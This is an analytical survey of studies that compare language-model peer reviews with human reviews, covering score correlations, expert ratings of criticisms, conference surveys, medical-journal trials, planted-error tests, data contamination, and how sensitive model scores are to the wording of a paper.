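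### Specialised reviewers at three conferences

Developers have built reviewing systems with several steps or several simulated reviewers, partly hoping to get better judgments than a single prompt gives. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) compared their system with three others on about 100 papers from each of NeurIPS 2024, ICML 2025 and ICLR 2025, half of them accepted.

Their system, Multi-Layered Review, runs mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and reviews the paper in three passes. It outlines the main ideas, then reads in detail and notes possible weaknesses, and then writes the review. A smaller model summarises the appendix so that the review doesn't fault the paper for leaving out something the appendix covers. The other systems were Liang and colleagues' single-prompt method, the reviewer from The AI Scientist, and AgentReview, which simulates reviewers, authors and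 an area chair.

Since the single-prompt method produces no score, Teo and colleagues removed the numbers from every system's reviews and had GPT-4.1 guess a score from the text. These are the Pearson correlations between the guessed scores and the human ones:

| | NeurIPS 2024 | ICML 2025 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Layered Review | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
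| Single prompt | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| AgentReview | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Teo and colleagues list a "human" correlation of 0.68 to 0.78 alongside these, which measures how well GPT-4.1 could guess a human reviewer's score from that reviewer's own text. This is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't measure how much two people agree, so it isn't evidence that humans agree with one another far better than any system agrees with them.

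More steps don't guarantee better scores. AgentReview is much more elaborate than a single prompt, but its scores mostly fell between 4 and 6, and its average scores for accepted and rejected papers were nearly the same. The single-prompt method was at a disadvantage because, as usual, it cut papers short. The systems also ran on different models, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from their design.

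With about 100 papers per conference, each correlation has a margin of error of 0.15 to 0.2. Multi-Layered Review has a higher correlation than The AI Scientist's reviewer at NeurIPS and ICLR and a slightly lower one at ICML. All three differences are smaller than the margin of error, and so is much of the variation between conferences.

Both systems also gave high scores to rejected papers. On a separate set of 50 rejected papers, most of them submitted to ICLR 2025, Multi-Layered Review averaged 6.44 and The AI Scientist's reviewer averaged 6.68. Both use an older NeurIPS scale on which 6 means "weak accept".

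### Why the choice of papers changes the correlation

The two best systems correlated more highly with humans at ICLR than at the other conferences, perhaps partly because of which papers were available. Unlike ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML publish reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree, and Teo and colleagues suggest that authors mostly agree when the paper came close to acceptance. Leaving out the weakest papers narrows the range of quality, which can lower the correlation.

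A narrower range of paper quality lowers the correlation between reviewers' scores even if the reviewers are just as accurate. Suppose each score is the paper's true quality plus some random error, and quality and error both have a variance of 1. Two reviewers' scores then correlate at 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. If the standard deviation of quality is halved, its variance falls to 0.25. The errors stay the same size, so the correlation falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.20.

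The same thing happens when researchers look at accepted or rejected papers separately. Hatzel and colleagues did this for the papers from ACL Rolling Review. The table gives correlations averaged over their five prompts:

| | All papers | Accepted only | Rejected only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.281 | 0.208 | 0.169 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.167 | 0.194 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.240 | 0.246 | 0.041 |
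| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.239 | 0.197 | 0.155 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.116 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.157 |

For five of the six models, the correlation was lower within each group than over all papers. Some of the agreement in the first column therefore comes from the models telling the two groups apart, as with the coarse model in the imaginary example. The models are worse at ordering papers within a group, which is harder for anyone.

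Scores from two human reviewers of the same paper correlated at 0.264, and Hatzel and colleagues note that Qwen's correlation with human scores was slightly higher, at 0.281. But they compared each model's score with whichever human score was closest to it. If two humans gave a paper 2 and 4 and the model gave it 4, only the 4 counted. The human figure had no such advantage, so Qwen's result doesn't show that it agrees with humans as well as they agree with each other.

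Agreement between human reviewers seemed to follow a different pattern, with a correlation of 0.210 on accepted papers and 0.408 on rejected ones. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that reviewers agree more easily on poor papers. That would fit the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, but only 26 of the rejected papers had more than one review, so the true correlation for rejected papers could be anywhere from near zero to about 0.7.

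The choice of papers can also make models look better than they would in practice. Orals make up a third of the papers that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez studied, but fewer than 2% of the ICLR papers they drew from. Including so many highly rated papers widens the range of human scores, which would raise the correlation. Fichtl and colleagues sampled at random, so their correlation of 0.60 for GPT-5 is a better guide to what to expect at a conference, despite the small number of papers.

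### Matching scores for different reasons

Hatzel and colleagues point out that two reviewers may hold the same opinion of a paper but score it differently because they expect different standards, and that scores may also match for the wrong reasons.

Teo and colleagues have some evidence that this happens. They labelled each strength and weakness in a set of reviews by the part of the paper it concerned, such as the method or the experiments, and by the quality it addressed, such as novelty or clarity. They then calculated how far each system's mix of comments was from the human mix, with 0 meaning identical:

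| | Difference from the human mix of comments | Correlation with human scores at ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.121 | −0.01 |
| AgentReview | 0.178 | 0.20 |
| Multi-Layered Review | 0.240 | 0.59 |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 0.266 | 0.54 |

The two systems whose scores followed human scores most closely wrote the least human-like comments. Multi-Layered Review, for instance, wrote more than human reviewers did about whether the results were valid and less about novelty and clarity. The two columns come from different papers, and four systems are too few to establish a general rule. Still, a system can clearly match human scores reasonably well without emphasizing the same topics as human reviewers.

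This matters less if a conference uses the scores only to decide which papers need more attention. Suppose a conference will accept 390 of 1,000 papers, the ICLR 2026 rate for papers that stayed in until a decision, and uses a model that, like Claude Sonnet 4.6, has a 71% chance of scoring an accepted paper above a rejected one. If the scores of accepted and rejected papers follow bell curves of equal width, the 200 lowest-scoring papers would include about 167 that the conference was going to reject and 33 that it was going to accept.

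Only about one in six of these papers would have been accepted, compared with 39% overall. That difference is large enough to help organisers decide, for example, where to send a limited number of extra reviewers. But the scores aren't accurate enough to justify rejecting the 200 papers automatically, because the conference would lose about 8% of the papers it would have accepted. Rejected authors would also get only a score, with no reliable explanation of what was wrong.

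## Whether the criticisms are correct and important

When a model makes a criticism that no human reviewer made, the model may be wrong or the humans may have missed a real problem. Measures of agreement don't distinguish between these cases, so someone who knows the subject has to read the paper and judge the criticism.

### Three questions about each criticism

In the largest such study, Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews of 82 *Nature*-family papers. Each scientist worked on papers from their own subfield. About half were university faculty, and the others were research scientists, postdocs and PhD students.

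The scientists answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. Is it correct? The problem has to exist in the paper, and the reviewer has to state it clearly.
2. If it is correct, how significant is it? A criticism scores 2 if fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 if it is marginal (a typo, for example), and 0 if the reviewer should have left it out.
3. If it scores at least 1, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

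A criticism is "fully positive" if it is correct, scores 2 for significance and has enough evidence. Incorrect criticisms never get a significance score, so a reviewer who makes many of them and a few excellent criticisms can still have a high average significance. The fully positive share avoids this problem because it is a share of all the criticisms the reviewer made.

For each paper, the scientists also named the best and worst of the human reviewers:

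| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more important. Allowing for the margin of error, GPT-5.2's lead in fully positive points is between about 3 and 20 percentage points. The leads of Claude and Gemini are small enough that they could be due to chance.

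The best human reviewer is a demanding comparison because the scientists picked that person with hindsight, separately for each paper, while each model was compared on nearly all the papers, including those where it did badly.

The evidence ratings are less impressive than they look, because the prompt required the agents to support every claim with quotations. In a review of a chemistry paper, one agent warned that a calculation could fail when a matrix became nearly singular. It quoted the paper, the authors' code and a warning from the software's documentation. A human reviewer suggested comparing the same paper's method with another common type of simulation, and supported this with half a sentence. Human reviewers write for editors and authors who know the field, and nobody had told these reviewers that their use of quotations would be rated.

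The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI, because the AI reviews had a distinctive layout and the survey asked which of them were as good as the human ones. Knowing this could have made the scientists judge the AI reviews more generously or more harshly.

### A higher share of good points, but fewer of them

The limit of five points per AI review probably raised the models' percentages in the table, although Kim and colleagues describe it as making the test harder for them. The agents had to choose their most serious points, while the human reports also included small remarks about wording or figures, which can't be fully positive even when they are correct.

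The totals look different from the percentages. If we count papers with two raters twice, the best human reviewers made 544 fully positive points, or about 5.0 per assessment. GPT-5.2 made 259, or about 2.4 per assessment, which is close to the worst human's 2.2. An author would get about twice as many useful criticisms from the best human as from GPT-5.2, but would have to read more minor ones to find them.

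This may explain why the scientists' opinions of whole reviews were less favourable to the models. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the best human's in 48.6% of assessments, and worse in the rest. They judged Claude's to be at least as good in 32.1% and Gemini's in 30.3%.

GPT-5.2 might have done better with a higher limit on the number of points. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, PeerReview Bench, a model rated the points instead of scientists. When the limit was raised from five points to 15, GPT-5.4 wrote twice as many, and the share that the model rated fully positive went from 93.8% to 95.5%.

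The scientists rated 81.8% of the points that only a model raised as correct, compared with 84.4% of the AI points that a human had also raised. The model-only points were less often rated highly significant, but 48.1% were fully positive, the same share as for the best human reviewer. An AI review contains about one model-only point, so adding an AI review to a human panel would give authors roughly one new, fully positive criticism for every two papers.

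### How far the scientists agreed

Kim and colleagues had a second scientist rate the points on 27 of the papers. The two scientists gave the same significance score to 59.9% of the points they both rated, compared with about 42% expected by chance. The significance of a criticism is therefore partly a matter of opinion, even among specialists. Averaging over many papers removes much of this noise, but the significance rating of any single criticism is unreliable.

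Agreement on correctness seems much better, at 85.8%. But the scientists called most points correct, so they would often have agreed by accident. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa for correctness was only 0.28, which implies that the two scientists would agree about 80% of the time by chance. If they were equally strict, each called about 11% of the criticisms incorrect and both called the same 4% incorrect, so when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed about a third of the time.

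Kim and colleagues prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which is 0.82 for the same ratings because it corrects for much less chance agreement when one answer is very common. AC1 is a fair summary of how often the scientists gave the same answer. It is less informative about whether they could agree on which criticisms were wrong, which an author who wants to dismiss a criticism needs to know.

The same problem affects model judges. A judge that called every criticism correct would have agreed with the scientists on correctness about 89% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with them 87.9% of the time. This is slightly more often than the scientists agreed with each other, and Kim and colleagues take it as support for using models as raters.

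The model judge on PeerReview Bench gave higher ratings than the scientists, especially to GPT-5.2. It rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's review points fully positive, while the scientists had rated 60.0% that way on nearly the same papers. The figures were 75.5% and 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53.4% and 50.2% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini was therefore about 36 percentage points with the model judge, compared with about 10 with the scientists. Kim and colleagues list leniency towards technically detailed criticism among the known faults of model judges, and this may have raised GPT-5.2's ratings.

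### What participants at AAAI-26 thought

The AAAI-26 conference, which added a GPT-5 review to every paper, asked authors, reviewers and senior committee members what they thought of individual reviews. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 were about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents marked their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. These are the differences in average response that Biswas and colleagues describe:

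| Statement about the review | AI minus human |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggests improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Overemphasises minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Contains technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

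AI reviews did better on six of the nine statements in the survey and worse on the other three. The abstract says that participants preferred AI reviews on "technical accuracy". That is true if accuracy means finding errors in the paper, but participants preferred human reviews when judging whether the review itself was free of errors.

Among the committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review raised a concern that a human would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it missed something a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that the AI review raised important points that the human reviews had omitted, and 37.6% disagreed.

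Only 13.8% of committee respondents said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. A review can be correct without changing anyone's opinion, for instance if it confirms what the reader already thought. But the figure would probably be higher if AI reviews often found serious errors that everyone else had missed.

The survey collected opinions about labelled AI reviews from people who chose to take part. AAAI-26 produced 22,977 AI reviews, so the survey covers at most 9% of them. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond, and 57.8% of respondents said they had expected AI reviews to be useful before the pilot.

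The mix of respondents also differed, with authors giving 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rate reviews more harshly, perhaps because the reviews criticise their own work, that alone would lower the average for human reviews. This can't be the whole explanation, because Biswas and colleagues looked at authors separately and found that they favoured AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

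The 320 written comments broadly fit the ratings. Respondents liked the detailed technical feedback and the suggestions they could act on. They complained that the reviews contained misreadings of equations and tables, were too long, and didn't separate important problems from unimportant ones well. Shortening the reviews should be easy, but Biswas and colleagues describe judging importance as an open research problem.

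### Paid experts against Claude

Referees at journals and conferences are usually unpaid and busy, so a model's reviews might be better simply because the referees put in too little effort. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tried to remove that advantage. They used reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard University service that they help run and that pays experts to comment on faculty members' drafts before submission to a journal. The sample had 124 drafts and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they had received as high or very high quality.

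Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice. In the "matched" condition, it had no tools and received the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers. In the "tuned" condition, it had a specially written prompt and web search, which it used about 12 times per review.

GPT-5.5 then judged the reviews. It first selected the topics a review should cover, using only the draft, so that figures, for example, would not count when a paper had none. It then compared the human and AI reviews on those topics and, in a separate test, ranked them overall.

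Times Higher Education reported in 2026 that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair and rated AI reviews higher on average in all seven areas assessed, including methods, theory and weaknesses. Three former editors of leading journals compared ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. If all three judged every pair, that is 26 of 30 judgments.

King and Worthington took several precautions against a biased judge:

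- The judge and the reviewer came from different companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.
- They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, in case GPT-5.5 simply preferred AI prose.
- They checked the claims in each review against the manuscript, in case the AI reviews were fluent but wrong. They report no invented sources and about a third as high a rate of incorrect claims as in the human reviews.
- They tested whether Claude had benefited from training data that included work published after the draft.

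They also had little reason to want this result. King told Times Higher Education that he had expected to find good reasons to use human reviewers, and that rapidPeer would now have to change what it does.

The political scientist Musgrave nevertheless argues in *The Machine Starts* that they overclaim. He objects that they have no placebo test to separate form from substance, but rewriting the human reviews is such a test, at least for wording. His better objection is that the judges compared the reviews without seeing the papers. They could therefore tell which review was more detailed and persuasive, but not whether its main criticism was right or whether both reviews missed a fatal flaw.

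The check against the manuscripts directly measures whether the criticisms are accurate, but not whether they are important. A review could consist entirely of accurate remarks about minor matters. A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer errors. If the rate is per claim, a review with a third of the error rate but three times as many claims would contain about as many mistakes.

Musgrave also objects to marking reviews against a list of topics. He thinks the best human reviews find the most important faults, rather than every fault, and help the editor reach a judgment. His objection matters less here than at a journal, because rapidPeer told its reviewers to be comprehensive and not to worry about whether a particular journal would accept the paper. The humans were trying to write the kind of review that the judges rewarded. But for the same reason, the result may not apply to referees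 whose main job is to advise an editor.

The human evidence is also limited. Even if the 30 judgments were independent, the editors' true rate of preference for AI reviews could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The real range is wider because the judgments cover only ten pairs and so aren't independent. The model judge's unanimous verdict on the whole sample is unlikely to be due to chance, but a larger sample wouldn't correct for any preference that GPT-5.5 applies to every pair.

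King and Worthington's work has not gone through peer review, and they did not measure whether authors who followed the AI reviews ended up with better papers.

### Medical journals

Results from medical journals are mixed. The least favourable to AI come from a 2026 study by Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok in the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*. The study compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles from *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points of substance than ChatGPT. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen papers for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context.

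Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, found nearly the opposite at a cardiology journal. They took 40 manuscripts, half accepted and half rejected, with 77 human reviews. They generated 41 reviews using Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in "deep research" mode, in which the model searches for information before answering. Two investigators reformatted all the reviews to hide which were AI-written, and two editors scored them from 0 to 2 on seven criteria.

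The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The largest differences were in precision (how specific and accurate the criticism was), at 1.90 for AI against 1.44 for humans, and in balance (how fairly the review treated strengths and weaknesses), at 1.88 against 1.42. In Zancanaro and colleagues' table, AI did significantly better on six of the seven criteria, and only politeness showed no clear difference. Their text reports five and describes the difference in the sixth, understanding of the manuscript, as modest, although it meets the same statistical threshold.

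Scores this close to the maximum make it hard to distinguish a good review from an excellent one. The investigators who reformatted the reviews also knew which ones were AI-written, and the editors may still have recognised some of them.

Zancanaro and colleagues regard agreement with the journal's final decision as their main result, since editors' opinions about style can't affect it. The AI recommendation matched the decision for 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5%). The majority of human reviewers matched it for 23 of 32 (71.9%), excluding eight manuscripts on which the human vote was tied. The humans had an advantage because the editor had read their reviews before deciding. The models may also have had an advantage, because all 40 papers, including the rejected ones, have since been published, and a model searching the web could have found the finished article and the name of the journal that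 accepted it.

The publisher of *The BMJ* has begun a larger study. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, reports preliminary results presented to the Peer Review Congress, a conference about scientific publishing. An experienced editor rated 25 AI reviews and 10 human reviews using the Review Quality Instrument, a standard questionnaire with eight items scored from 1 to 5. The AI reviews came from five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, all given the same simple prompt.

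The AI reviews scored higher on identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.12 against 2.70), on comments about writing, tables and figures (3.72 against 1.80), and on constructiveness (4.00 against 3.00). But the 35 reviews covered only five submissions, and one person rated them all. Five AI reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence, so the differences are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. Alahdab and colleagues plan to cover 200 submissions to four journals, add a second editor and ask the authors for their opinions.

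### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can avoid arguments about who is right by putting known errors into a paper and counting how many a reviewer finds. In early 2023, Kadi and Aslaner (2024), in *Exploring ChatGPT's abilities in medical article writing and peer review*, tried a version of this by having ChatGPT (GPT-4) review 15 short medical articles. It missed major inconsistencies in articles whose content they had changed significantly.

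Newer models do far better. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* (2026) describes a test in which a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California reused three clinical trial reports from a 2008 experiment. In 2008, 607 human reviewers found on average 27% of the errors planted in the reports, such as a flawed procedure for assigning patients at random. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and the weakest of 15 models found more than half.

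Part of the gap between humans and models comes from how they were compared. Nobody had told the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and some may have stopped once they found a good reason to reject the paper. The computer scientist Nihar Shah called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model doesn't stop early. Models could also have learned about the 2008 experiment during training, although the best results were just as high (up to 99%) in further tests on 58 trials published in 2026.

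Tests with planted errors measure how many real problems a reviewer finds, but not how many false ones it reports. A model that objected to every sentence would catch every planted error. The 96% detection rate therefore doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that AI reviewers make more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer does.

### Why the results conflict

The choice of model matters. Kim and colleagues gave three models the same papers, tools and instructions, and the scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's points fully positive, compared with 50% of Gemini's. Many of the less favourable comparisons used older or weaker models. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* covers 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of them, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. At the cardiology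 journal, AI reviews recommended rejection 41% of the time, close to the 36% for human reviews.

But the models' age can't be the whole explanation, because Alahdab and colleagues got favourable ratings with models that were already old. Instructions also make a difference. On PeerReview Bench, the agent that Kim and colleagues built with Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 4.7 points per paper, and the model judge rated 71% of them fully positive. OpenAIReview, which uses the same model, wrote 18.6 points per paper, and only 58% were rated fully positive.

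How the reviews were judged probably explains more of the conflict between the medical journals. Alahdab and colleagues had an editor rate qualities such as constructiveness, which language models are naturally good at. Rajakumar and colleagues compared the variety of points the reviews raised. A journal article usually has at least two human reports, written by people with different interests, and these tend to raise a wider range of points than one report from ChatGPT. Both results could be right about the same set of reviews.

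Poor human reviews help explain some of the models' wins, but not all. In the scientists' ratings, the best human scored 12 percentage points above the worst, and GPT-5.2 beat the best human by about the same margin. Gemini looks better than human reviewers or only equal to them, depending on which humans it is compared with. Zancanaro and colleagues deliberately kept weak human reviews in their sample because editors receive them in practice. But King and Worthington used some of the best human reviews available and still found a larger AI advantage than anyone else.

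The results on accuracy are the hardest to reconcile. King and Worthington found far fewer incorrect claims in AI reviews than in human ones, while the scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues found more, at least compared with the best human reviewer. The AAAI-26 respondents also thought that AI reviews contained more technical errors. King and Worthington used Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than the models in the other two studies. It also had a simpler task than the agents that Kim and colleagues used, because it worked from one manuscript, while half of the papers given to those agents came with 18 or more code files. The two teams also counted different mistakes. Checking a review against the manuscript will expose a false claim that a control group was missing, but it may take a specialist to recognise that a suitable control group was wrongly called unsuitable.

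## What can make measured agreement misleading

A model can agree or disagree with human reviewers for reasons that have little to do with judging science. Its training data may have included their reviews, or it may have been given a different version of the paper from the one they reviewed. Another model may also have written some of the "human" reviews. The wording of the paper or the prompt can also change the model's scores.

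### Papers the model has seen before

Language models learn from text on the web, where ICLR's papers, reviews and decisions are all public. A model's training data may therefore include the human reviews of a paper that a researcher later asks the model to review, a problem known as contamination. Even a vague association between the paper's title and other people's praise could move the model's score closer to the human one.

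The usual remedy is to test the model only on papers that came out after its training cutoff, the date after which its developers collected no more text. But a paper, its reviews and its decision can become public at different times. Macharla Vasu and colleagues chose models with cutoffs before 2026 so that the training data could not include ICLR's decisions for that year. However, the reviews had been public since November 2025, so a model with a December cutoff could have been trained on them.

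*SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, uses a stricter date. Its analysis of ICLR 2026 papers includes only models with documented cutoffs before September 2025. Its creators claim only that this reduces the risk of contamination, since authors may, for example, have posted a paper online before submitting it.

By this standard, the best evidence that a model can rank papers holds up fairly well. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, before the ICLR 2026 deadline, so its correlation of 0.60 with human scores can't come from having seen that year's reviews. It may have seen the referees' reports on the journal papers that Fichtl and colleagues used, because *Nature Communications* accepted those papers in 2024 and 2025 and published the reports. GPT-5 covered 1.9 times as many of the human criticisms as another human did at ICLR, and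 2.4 times as many at the journal. Contamination could explain the higher ratio at the journal, but so could chance, given a sample of 31 journal papers.

Hatzel and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have trained on some of the 984 papers the models reviewed. All the accepted papers in the sample appeared at a 2025 conference, so a model might have given higher scores to papers in its training data. But the models' scores followed the human scores so weakly that this can't have raised the measured agreement much.

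An agent with web access can also look up information that was not in its training data. Turning search off, as Fichtl and colleagues did, prevents this but also stops the model from checking whether an idea is new. Kim and colleagues blocked only the publisher's sites, so their agents could still find later work. A more direct check is to compare a model's performance on papers from before and after its training cutoff. The AI Scientist did this for its automated reviewer.

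### Revised papers

Giving the model a revised paper usually makes agreement look too low, unlike contamination, which inflates it. Suppose a human reviewer makes eight criticisms, and the authors fix four of the problems before publication. A model that would have raised two of the eight from the original might raise only one from the final version, so its coverage falls from 25% to 12.5%. A second human reviewer who read the original and also raised two of the eight would still cover 25%. The model then looks half as good as the second reviewer, although it would have matched that reviewer on the original manuscript.

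A revised paper can also reveal what its reviewers said or whether it was accepted. If the authors have added a paragraph defending their choice of datasets, a model may guess that a reviewer criticized that choice. The final version of an accepted paper may name the conference that published it, which reveals the decision.

The problem affects large public collections. Fichtl and colleagues point out that a set of 55,906 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2026 and a large collection of *Nature Communications* papers both contain revised versions.

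To avoid the problem, Fichtl and colleagues used early downloads from ICLR and manuscripts from Research Square, and Kim and colleagues also used Research Square. Kim and colleagues kept only the first round of referee reports, since later reports respond to later drafts. These precautions left the two teams with only 31 and 82 journal papers, while Liang and colleagues had 3,096 in 2023.

### Human reviews that a model wrote

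Researchers who compare a model with human reviewers assume that humans wrote the human reviews, but for recent conferences that is often untrue.

The best evidence on how reviewers use models comes from ICML 2026, which ran an experiment with two policies. One banned language models at every stage. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, describe the results. (This is a different Kim from the one who led the study of *Nature*-family papers.) Authors of 16,877 papers had agreed to the permissive policy. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to the ban and left the rest where they were:

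| | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Sampled reviews that a detector classed as human-written | 58.8% | 37.0% |

Allowing reviewers limited use of language models made almost no difference to scores or decisions. Area chairs rated the reviews slightly higher under the permissive policy, but adjusting for review length removed about half of that difference. The organisers also randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to one policy or the other. On the 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points.

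This tested the policy rather than the models, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) reported using a language model. Of the 425 reviewers under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. About 16% had a model draft an outline or part of the review, and about 15% had it identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. The true figures may be higher, because the survey excluded reviewers whom the organisers had caught, and others may not have wanted to admit breaking the rules.

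According to the detector, the ban raised the share of human-written reviews by only about 22 percentage points. If the policy affected scores only by changing who used a model, dividing the small difference in scores by 0.22 gives the effect of using a model on the reviews that the ban changed. Allowing for the margin of error in the scores, that effect could be anywhere from lowering a score by about 0.1 points to raising it by about 0.2. The effect is still small, but it applies only to reviewers who used a model when allowed and stopped when told to. The experiment can't show how models affected the scores of reviewers who ignored the ban, who may be the most likely to let a model judge the paper.

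ICLR probably has the same problem. Bradley Emi of Pangram, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, ran the public ICLR 2026 reviews through one of its detectors. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that a model fully wrote 15,899 reviews and that more than half of all reviews showed some use of AI. ICLR responded to the wider concerns by restating its rule that reviewers must disclose any use of a model and take responsibility for what it writes.

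Emi has an obvious commercial interest in a high figure, but he did check for false alarms by running the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it never labelled a human review as fully machine-written. Reviewers in 2022 weren't polishing their text with ChatGPT, though, so this check can't show how well the detector handles polished reviews. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often labelled human reviews as machine-written after a model had polished them. Kim, Deng and colleagues also used Pangram's software for their own detection figures, so those figures don't independently confirm Emi's.

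In studies of agreement, who thought of the criticisms matters more than who wrote the sentences. A reviewer might have a model write up their rough notes, and the review would look machine-written even though the criticisms were human. Another reviewer might ask a model for a list of weaknesses and rewrite it in their own words, and a detector would probably miss the model's involvement.

A rough calculation shows how much machine-written reviews could distort overlap. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, about 3% of pairs of points matched between two humans, about 5% between a human and an AI reviewer, and about 21% between two AI reviewers. Suppose that models wrote 21% of the "human" reviews in a sample:

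- Between a model and the supposed humans, the match rate would be 0.79 × 5% + 0.21 × 21%, or 8.4%.
- Between two supposed humans, it would be 0.79² × 3% + 2 × 0.79 × 0.21 × 5% + 0.21² × 21%, or 4.5%.

Both figures are too high, but the first has risen by about two-thirds and the second by about half. The model would therefore seem to have improved relative to the humans even though its reviews had not changed. The actual distortion at ICLR may be smaller, because the AI reviewers in that study all had the same prompt, while ICLR's reviewers would have used many different ones.

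Three of the comparisons described earlier, including the one by Fichtl and colleagues, used human reviews from ICLR 2026. If Emi's estimate is right, about 40 of the 192 human reviews in Fichtl and colleagues' study were fully machine-written. Researchers could leave out reviews that a detector flags and check whether the results change. They could also use reviews from before ChatGPT, but current models are more likely to have trained on those, so choosing papers by date can't solve both problems.

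### Scores that depend on wording

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested whether models score the same research differently when the writing changes. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers in several ways. One pair of versions differed in how confident the authors sounded. For example, "our method improves accuracy" might become "our method appears to improve accuracy" in the cautious version. In another pair, one version had features typical of native English and the other had features typical of non-native English, such as a wider or narrower vocabulary, but neither had grammatical errors.

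The instructions told Claude to keep the scientific content, length and structure the same. Automated checks found that 57–80% of the sentences were identical to the originals and that the rest were close in meaning. Six models then reviewed each version separately, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues counted any score above 4.5 as an acceptance. These are the results for confidence:

| Model | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average score, confident / cautious | Accepted only in confident version | Accepted only in cautious version |
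|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 / 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 / 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 / 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 / 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 / 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 / 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All six models gave the confident versions of the papers higher average scores, by less than a point. Claude's scores were close to the acceptance cut-off, so a small shift changed many of its decisions. Gemma and Qwen accepted nearly everything, so their decisions hardly changed even though their scores did. Some of the changes are noise, especially for Gemini, which often gives the same paper different scores. Every model gave the native and non-native versions almost the same average scores.

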